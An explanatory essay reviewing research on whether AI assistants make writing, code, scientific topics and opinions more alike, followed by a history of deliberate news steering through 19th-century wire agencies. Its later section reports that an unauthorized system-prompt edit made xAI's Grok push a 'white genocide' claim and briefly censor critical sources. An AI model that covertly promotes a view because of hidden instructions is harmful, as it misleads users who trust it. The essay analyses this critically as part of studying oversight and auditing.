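In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an analysis of more than 880,000 texts by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, mostly at the University of Southern California. The texts included Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that writing style became sharply less varied when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that greater use of AI was associated with a further decline in variety.

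A before-and-after study has to separate the effect of an event from a trend that had already begun. A common method is to fit the equation y = a + bt + cP + dtP, where y is the variation among a month's texts, t is the number of months since an assistant's release, and P is 0 before the release and 1 after it. In this equation, b is the old trend, c is the jump at the release, and d is the change in trend. If variation had been falling by 0.1 points a month, dropped by 5 points at the release and then fell by 0.3 points a month, c would be −5 and d would be −0.2.

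Comparisons of writing before and after ChatGPT can be very misleading if they ignore trends that were already under way. The share of computer science papers that present five standard sections in the same order rose from 25% in 2015 to 55% in 2025. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that this rise began well before ChatGPT and that the trend did not change after its release.

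The immediate drop in the study of 880,000 texts is a little surprising, because few writers can have been using ChatGPT in its first weeks. A decline that follows AI use is more convincing, provided the estimate of AI use is sound. Researchers seldom know which texts a model helped to write, so they often infer it from the wording. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, scored biomedical papers by how closely their language resembled AI-assisted writing. The average score was 0.19 in 2025, but it was already 0.05 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a score of about 0.05 is probably background error. Such estimates can also make an argument circular, because texts classed as AI-assisted for containing words common in AI writing will resemble each other partly by definition.

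Sourati's team avoided that problem in a second test, in which three older models rewrote thousands of texts written by people. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that rewriting reduced variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Software was also six percentage points less accurate at guessing writers' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts. For example, the link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened, although the link between negative words and neuroticism remained.

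In 87% of cases, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. Reports that style converged while meaning stayed the same are based on this result. But the score compares each text with its own rewrite, so it can't show whether different writers' ideas have become more alike since 2022. Wright and colleagues also showed that a sentence and its exact denial can score very high, so a high score can hide an important change.

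In a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages, Pew Research Center found that words typical of AI writing rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. Em dashes nearly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.2. Models may have written many of these pages, so the counts don't measure how much people have changed their own writing habits.

Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 common words in 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words, including "underscore", became significantly more common, and 199, including "good" and "happen", became less common. Another 71, including "delve", rose and then fell. In all, about 7% of the tracked words changed. The researchers call this vocabulary negligibly small, but they are comparing it with the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers, which presumably include many names, codes and misprints.

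They also measured the variety of words within each paper, as the average share of distinct words in each run of 50 words. The trend did not change significantly in 2022 in any of the five disciplines they studied. This is compatible with the findings of Sourati's team, because each paper can use a wide range of words even if all the papers use the same ones.

### Wording and method in computer code

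Wording is easier to separate from ideas in computer code than in prose. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so Burtch could compare entries without worrying that people had changed topics.

One number shows how a shared habit can spread. Programs that use randomness often start from a "seed", which lets other people reproduce the results, and programmers generally treat the choice of number as unimportant. Many already chose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. At ChatGPT's release, about 42% of the entries that set a seed used 42, and by May 2026 92% did. The share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and rose by about 1.2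 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92 points, but in the regression results that figure is the increase in the rate.)

Burtch measured wording by counting the terms and pairs of adjacent terms in each entry, giving more weight to those that appear in few entries. Burtch measured approach with an embedding model trained to find code that does similar things. Burtch first removed comments and hid the seeds. Burtch tested both measures on programs that combined five statistical methods with five ways of naming variables. The embedding model placed programs closer together when they used the same method, and the word counts did so when they used the same variable names.

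Burtch then calculated the average distance between entries in each contest and the effective number of directions in which they differed. The second measure uses the same entropy formula as the effective number of claims. The table shows how the monthly trend changed after ChatGPT's release, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Wording | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance between entries | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
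| Effective number of directions | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | 0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

The effective number of directions, the second measure, fell from about 33 to 28 for wording by mid-2026 but stayed at about 25 for approach. The difference between wording and approach is less clear in the distances, because the interval for approach includes a decline as large as the one estimated for wording.

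Another of Burtch's tests did find some convergence in approach. Burtch trained a program to recognize comments written by AI and used it to estimate the share of entries in each contest that had AI help. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the average distance between entries was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach, and both differences were statistically significant. The effective number of directions for approach did not change significantly. The study therefore suggests that wording converged more than approach, but it is weaker evidence that approach did not converge at all.

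The pattern also appears among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so new contestants who rely on AI don't explain it. The convergence was greatest in variable names and in the code for loading and plotting data, and it did not extend to calls to machine-learning algorithms. Burtch suggests that people tell an assistant which method to use but leave it to fill in the rest, so variety remains in what people still decide for themselves.

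Kaggle contests with more similar entries also had larger falls in accuracy between the public leaderboard and the private one. Contestants in those contests may have made the same error by tuning their programs too closely to the same visible data. But this is only a correlation, and Burtch does not claim that similarity caused the falls.

### The range of topics in science

Scientists who use AI may become more productive while science as a whole studies a narrower range of topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those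 who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using an embedding model to give each paper a position and calculating how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, a pattern the researchers compare to searching under a lamp post.

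The comparison can't establish the abstract's claim that AI is shrinking the range of topics scientists study. Telescopes did not narrow physics, even though papers that use them probably cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of the field. AI would narrow science as a whole only if AI papers replaced more varied work. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the papers in the study, and most used older methods such as image-recognition networks, not assistants. The researchers describe their results for the years since ChatGPT's release as preliminary, though consistent with the earlier ones.

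Bekkerman and colleagues looked for narrowing across all papers, whether or not the authors had used AI. They compared random pairs of papers by their technical terms, on a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Topics in physics and mathematics were about as diverse after 2022 as before. Computer science had been narrowing steadily since 2015 as researchers moved into areas such as deep learning, and if anything the narrowing slowed slightly after 2021.

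Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike faster after 2022, but much of the change came from standard passages about licensing, data sharing and each author's contribution, which more journals had begun to include. When researchers removed 105 of these stock terms, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

Zheng and colleagues found signs of broadening among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. Papers in the main fields also became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics, which suggests that scientists were not becoming more alike by all moving into the same few fields.

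Scientific research topics have therefore shown little sign of narrowing overall since 2022. But papers often appear a year or more after researchers choose their topics, and both studies end in 2025, so the studies mostly reflect choices people made with much weaker assistants than today's.

### Whether thought follows language

In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that assistants standardize people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language. They say that models favour common phrasing and ideas, especially those of wealthy, English-speaking people. When millions of people see the same suggestions, they may recall the same memories and think of the same ideas. They also warn that the models' step-by-step reasoning could discourage people from thinking more intuitively.

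Burtch cites this review as an example of claims that readers should treat with caution, because people can express different ideas in similar language. Two letters to a newspaper might both contain "delve" and "underscore" while one supports the levees and the other opposes them. Different wording can also express the same ideas, as when several news sites use AI to reword the same wire story. In experiments that Burtch cites, stories became more alike when writers used ideas from AI, but ChatGPT polished students' solutions to problems without narrowing their ideas.

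Burtch is right that similar wording is not enough to show similar thinking. Much of the review's evidence also concerns what models write, such as answers that reflect Western assumptions, rather than how their users think. But the contests favour variety, because contestants gain by finding something their rivals have missed and many know enough to choose a method themselves. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, or when people trust the model to choose the approach.

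The same distinction is useful for political opinion. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a letter opposing the levees has already taken a side and leaves only the wording to it, while someone who asks what the town should do about flooding also leaves it much of the thinking. The concern about standardized thought is most plausible in the second case, which can't be tested with the code or the scientific papers.

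### Chat logs and opinion

Chat logs are closer to people's thinking than published text is. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) warns of a feedback loop in which assistants learn from their own users, like the loop in the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues. Suppose residents who overestimate the cost of the levees tell an assistant their figures, and it raises its own estimate. The residents may then take the higher estimate as independent support, although it came partly from them.

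In the researchers' model, this double counting leads everyone to a confident false belief if trust is high enough. The condition is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the assistant's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the assistant. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as if it were as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough. Real populations have some protection that the model leaves out, because people check facts and assistants also learn from sources other than their users.

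Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in users' messages and to pick out the 2.5% that concerned morality, politics or religion. A program arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. The diversity score depends on the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, messages whose concepts all fell within a branch of 1,000 would score about 0.5.

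Among people using GPT-4, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year, but among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 it rose. The researchers then checked whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to an updated model. It did at all three switches they could study, and most of their other measures showed the same pattern. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after the updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

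Slow changes in the world don't easily explain a sudden shift on the day of an update. But an update changes many things about a model, and users may have asked for different kinds of help because the new version was better at some tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and don't know why the drops occurred.

The logs also record the topics people wrote about, so the study is only indirect evidence about what they believed. If a supporter and an opponent of abortion both stop asking about religion and start asking about abortion law, their messages become less diverse even though their opinions differ as much as before.

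Political topics are a small part of what people discuss with assistants. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting, even though the midterms were weeks away. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on politics, policy or social issues, and fewer than three on elections or voting. Individual issues come up even less often, and on the platform Velez and colleagues built, only one conversation in 2,500 was about abortion.

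Nobody appears to have published a panel survey tracking whether people's opinions grow more alike as they start using assistants. The studies of AI outages and of Italy's ChatGPT ban measured programmers' output, not beliefs. The effect of assistants on the spread of public opinion outside experiments therefore remains unmeasured.

National trends in polarization can't show whether assistants narrow opinion. Suppose party conflict and social media widen the spread of opinion by 3% in a year while assistants narrow it by 1%. Surveys would show the spread growing by about 2%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that assistants had no narrowing effect.

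### Why the effect is hard to observe

Heavy users of assistants often differed from other people before they started using them. Zheng and colleagues matched scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing with others of the same field, career stage, productivity and type of country. The heavy AI writers had already been publishing in more fields before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. Data from 2025 alone would have made the whole difference look like an effect of AI. AI may not have caused even the widening, since the same scientists may have been quicker to adopt other new tools.

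A survey of opinion would have the same difficulty. Following people over time helps, but those who start using an assistant may be the ones whose views were about to change anyway.

Another obstacle is that people who never use an assistant still read and hear what assistants have written. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", were becoming more common in everyday conversation. People could pick up arguments from assistants second-hand in the same way.

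Non-users are a poor comparison group because assistants can also affect them through articles and conversations. Suppose assistants reduce the spread of opinion by 10% among users and by 4% among everyone else. If the two groups started equally varied, the users' spread would now be only about 6% smaller than the non-users', so the comparison would miss more than a third of the effect on users. If everyone were equally exposed, it would find no effect. Comparing the whole population before and after ChatGPT's release avoids this problem but leaves no unexposed group to show what else changed.

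AI companies hold the most useful records. OpenAI and Google can observe what hundreds of millions of people ask and when each model changed, whereas WildChat covers one website for one year, with a four-month gap in its GPT-4 data. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to test for a feedback loop, because they could randomly assign users different versions of a model and follow them for a long time. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either group would also need to survey users, because chat logs seldom record what people believed before a conversation or what they still believe a month later.

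## Deliberate steering, and attempts to limit it

An AI company that can give users different versions of a model and record how they respond could also use the model to promote a view deliberately. Most of the sameness that wire services produced was unplanned, but people who controlled a central supplier sometimes used it for their own ends, and outsiders could take many years to find out.

### Subsidies and favours

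Nalbach's *"Poisoned at the Source"?* (2003) uses company and state records to trace what firms and governments gave Reuters, Havas, Wolff's and AP. The agencies needed to look impartial, and Reuters' board said in 1871 that its success mainly depended on this. But outside help was tempting because political news could lose money even for a near-monopoly. Wolff's ran its political service at a deficit and made its profits elsewhere, partly from news for the financial exchanges.

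Wolff's circulated reports from Krupp, the German steel and arms maker, and promised that Krupp would be first to see the political and general news the agency sent to Essen, the company's home town. Governments also had power over the agencies, because they owned the telegraph lines. In 1875 a German official saw little use in a new contract, because the state could always revoke the existing one if a proposed international news company harmed the national interest.

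The records are most specific about Russia, whose finance ministry paid French newspapers and agencies during the unrest of 1905. Havas received 5,000 francs a month that summer, and another of its services received 1,500. In December, Havas complained to Giaccone that the telegrams he was sending from St Petersburg were of "an exaggerated blackness". It asked for "Facts, without commentary, if you please."

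Havas appears to have softened its news because it was paid, but the letter doesn't prove this. Havas said people were accusing it of hostility to Russia, and an editor might respond to that by asking for plain facts, even without a bribe. Several newspapers received more money than Havas. French readers did not see the evidence until 1923, 18 years after the payments, when the newspaper L'Humanité began to publish the Russian agent's letters.

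The agencies' surviving records are uneven. Reuters has an extensive archive and Havas's papers are in the French national archives, but bombing destroyed Wolff's records in the Second World War, and AP has no company archive from the nineteenth century. Finding less about steering by AP is therefore weak evidence that AP did less of it. Nalbach concludes that the agencies' news was, if not poisoned, at least "dammed up, filtered, channeled, or watered down".

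AP agreed in writing never to support a competing telegraph company in return for exclusive access to Western Union's lines, according to Lasar's (2011) popular history of the telegraph. A Senate investigation in 1874 found that Western Union then cited the newspapers' silence as evidence that nobody wanted a change. A newspaper that criticized AP risked losing its membership, so agreement in the press was a poor guide to what editors thought.

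### The election of 1876

The best-known accusation against AP concerns the presidential election between Republican Rutherford B. Hayes and Democrat Samuel Tilden. Hayes lost the popular vote by more than 250,000 but won the electoral college by one vote after a months-long dispute over several states. William Henry Smith, who ran AP's western branch, supported Hayes. Hayes's diary, published by the Ohio History Connection, lists Smith in the party that travelled with him to Washington in March 1877.

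Historians have good grounds for saying AP's coverage was slanted. According to Cameron Blevins, Blondheim's history of the wires describes the coverage as extremely biased towards Hayes, at a time when AP was cultivating a reputation for objectivity. Lasar also reports that Western Union secretly gave Smith leading Democrats' telegrams during the dispute, and that Smith passed the information to Hayes's side with advice on what to do.

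Accounts of election night differ. According to History News Network, which draws on Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, Western Union leaked a telegram to the New York Times showing that the Democrats weren't sure they had won, and the Times alerted the Republicans. Lasar writes that the Democrats revealed their doubts themselves by asking the Times for the latest results. In *Disputed Election*, Hoogenboom writes that Daniel Sickles, a Republican, telegraphed the disputed states before the editor of the Times reached party headquarters. If so, the Republicans had begun to contest the result without the newspaper's help.

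It is even harder to say whether any of this made Hayes president. ArtsJournal's *How Big Tech Took Over Our Culture and Subverted Democracy* (2017) reproduces a New Yorker passage suggesting that he might have lost without the journalists' scheming. Wu is more cautious, and in an extract on Dialogic (2013) calls Western Union's power "just one factor". Hayes won by one electoral vote, so many factors could each have been decisive. The telegrams also changed hands after people had voted, so they could have helped Hayes's strategists but not changed anyone's vote. AP's slanted reports may have made the public more willing to accept the outcome, but nobody measured that.

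Tilden's supporters noticed the slant within months and called the agency the "Hayessociated Press". The private telegrams were harder to investigate. A Senate committee under a Republican chairman kept them for two months without letting Democrats review them, then returned them to Western Union, and most were destroyed. According to American Heritage, leaked copies of some that survived later showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the officials counting the votes. The people who controlled the files therefore had some influence over which party's misconduct historians can document.

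### Changing a chatbot's instructions

Anyone who wanted to slant a wire service had to persuade or pay many people. A chatbot's developer can change millions of answers by editing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation.

At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the prompt of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI publicly blamed an "unauthorized modification" on 16 May. IT-Online quotes the company as saying the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

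xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the edit. Grok's replies stated that the prompt had instructed it to accept the claim of genocide as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable. This was the second time xAI had blamed an unauthorized change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did so in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources that had accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

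xAI promised stricter reviews, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. The last promise soon proved useful. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and outsiders could see that the published prompt now told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. xAI removed that line. But it later put most of the blame on a separate update, which it said had been active for 16 hours. Publishing a prompt shows only some of what determines an answer.

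Users caught the May edit quickly because it was so clumsy. If a company instead raised the share of answers favouring new levees from 50% to 55%, no single user could notice. An auditor would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The audit would be inexpensive, but possible only if someone had saved the earlier answers.

### Official rules and company tests

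Governments can influence several suppliers at once. In July 2025 Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, and companies can comply partly by disclosing their prompts and tests. It could still affect the public if a company prefers to maintain one version of its model. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, so its idea of neutrality is open to political dispute.

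China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, public chatbots there have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard tells developers to test their models on questions the models should refuse, and to ensure they refuse at least 95% of them. It also limits refusals of acceptable questions to 5%, so a developer can't comply by having the model avoid politics altogether. Both governments published their rules, but it is hard to tell which answers a company changed because of a rule and which it would have given anyway.

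Developers have also begun to test their own models for political bias, and in late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test. Anthropic asks a model to help opposite political sides with the same kind of task, such as writing an essay for a policy and another against it, and uses a second model to judge whether the two responses are equally good. Anthropic's models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

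A rival came out ahead in Anthropic's own test, which is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic still chose the topics, the scoring rules and the judge. Comparing paired essays also can't show whether a model leaves out a third option that neither side proposed. If every developer trained its models to do well on similar tests, the models' political answers could become both fairer and more alike.

### AP's territories and its main rival

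Congress spent decades considering what to do about AP and Western Union. Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* counts 96 bills and resolutions and 48 committee reports between 1870 and 1910. One obstacle may have been that few people knew AP existed. Blondheim (2004) observes in *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* that nearly every literate American saw AP's news daily, but Western Union was the household name.

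In 1910 Congress defined telegraph and telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve all customers without discrimination. The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing Wu's book in The American Prospect (2011), argues that such rules matter more for free expression than the number of firms does. The early US Post Office was a monopoly, but it carried newspapers at subsidized rates whatever their politics. Common-carrier rules are hard to apply to an AI assistant because it writes messages itself instead of delivering other people's.

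AP's contracts eventually brought it before the Supreme Court. Many members had a "protest right", which let them object when a local competitor applied to join. Only a vote of four fifths of the members could overrule an objection, and this happened six times. In 1900 the right belonged to 260 newspapers and usually covered a radius of 10 to 30 miles. In 1928 AP extended it to everyone who had been a member for more than five years.

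According to Le (2024), in *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts*, these contracts helped create AP's main competitor, United Press (UP). A large agency has more local news to share and more members to split its costs, so newcomers start at a serious disadvantage. Le estimates that around 1910, joining UP cost a newspaper more than four times as much per local resident as joining AP. But newspapers shut out by AP's members had little choice. AP already had a member in almost half of UP's markets, and those markets contained nearly all the people UP reached.

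Le modeled newspapers' decisions to open and to join an agency, then simulated how many members the agencies would have had under different contracts. Under "exclusive dealing," AP's members could not also buy UP's service. Membership under the actual arrangement is set to 100, and Le assumes that UP stays in business throughout.

| Contracts allowed | AP membership | UP membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
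| Exclusive territories (as happened) | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 108 | 65 |
| Exclusive dealing only | 117 | 63 |
| Both | 112 | 85 |

Without exclusive territories, UP would probably not have survived. Its lost revenue would have passed $1 million within four years, more than its owners had ever valued the agency at. After eight years, the loss would have approached the value of founder E. W. Scripps's entire newspaper estate. But the model doesn't account for how much Scripps was willing to lose. He was already subsidizing UP heavily, and said he wanted anyone to be able to start a newspaper in any American city.

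The contracts still did some harm. Le estimates that readers would have been about 4% better off without them, because newspapers would have competed more. If AP had kept its exclusive territories and had no rival, readers would have been about 12% worse off. These figures measure what readers would pay for, not the range of views they could find.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that AP could not use its membership rules to protect members from competitors. The case arose after AP turned away the Chicago Sun, a new rival to the Chicago Tribune. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the public needed information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". The ruling helped new newspapers compete, but it did so by letting more of them print the same AP copy.

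UP's successor, United Press International, sold for one dollar in 1982. From 1960 to 1975, AP already supplied most of the wire copy in the Southern newspapers that McRae studied. The ruling may have contributed to UP's decline by removing its captive customers, but Le attributes the decline to television and falling newspaper advertising.

### Whether rivals supplied different news

Le's estimates also indirectly measure how much the agencies' news differed. Readers valued having two agencies in one newspaper at about 70% to 80% of the sum of the services' separate values. If the services were equally valuable, 50% would mean that the second added nothing, and 100% would mean that they didn't overlap at all. The second agency therefore added roughly half its stand-alone value, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to most of that value, partly because few newspapers took both.

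Le says Hearst founded the International News Service mainly to promote his political views, and it took such a pro-German line in the First World War that the Allies banned it from their cables. Competition did produce different content in this case, but the difference came from an owner who was deliberately steering the news. Readers who could compare the service with AP were probably better off than those who had only one of the two.

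A larger dispute about diversity took place at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organization. In the 1970s, governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America complained that four Western agencies (AP, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the world's foreign news and covered poorer countries mainly when something went wrong. In 1975, a group of non-aligned countries began pooling dispatches from their own agencies. In 1980, a UNESCO commission led by the Irish statesman Seán MacBride called for a more balanced flow of news.

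Western governments and publishers feared that this would give states more control over journalists. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, partly over this dispute, and Britain left a year later. Both sides were partly right. The big agencies did decide much of what people in one poor country learned about another, but many agencies in the pool belonged to governments, so it added suppliers without adding much independent reporting. The pool faded away in the 1990s.

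### Asking assistants for more than one answer

Michal Shur-Ofry, a law professor, has proposed "multiplicity" as a principle for regulating AI, under which assistants should show users that other answers and points of view exist, instead of giving only the most popular one. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) gives the example of asking ChatGPT for important figures of the nineteenth century. ChatGPT's choices, such as Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria, were all reasonable but mostly came from the English-speaking world.

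One suggestion is to make it easy for users to raise the temperature, the setting that makes unlikely words more common. In the earlier tree example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut oak from 60% of answers to 43% and lift baobab from 5% to 12%. But a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common whether or not they are correct. If a model gives the right date for a flood 90% of the time and one wrong date the other 10%, the same change would raise the wrong date to 25%. Shur-Ofry's alternative, a notice that other answers exist, avoids this problem and seems better suited to political questions.

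The proposal also calls for a variety of AI systems, so that people can easily get a second opinion. A second opinion would have worked well against Grok's instructions in May 2025, because no rival had them. It would help little with the lean towards existing climate policy that six chatbots shared, and not at all when a government requires every supplier in the country to give the same answer.
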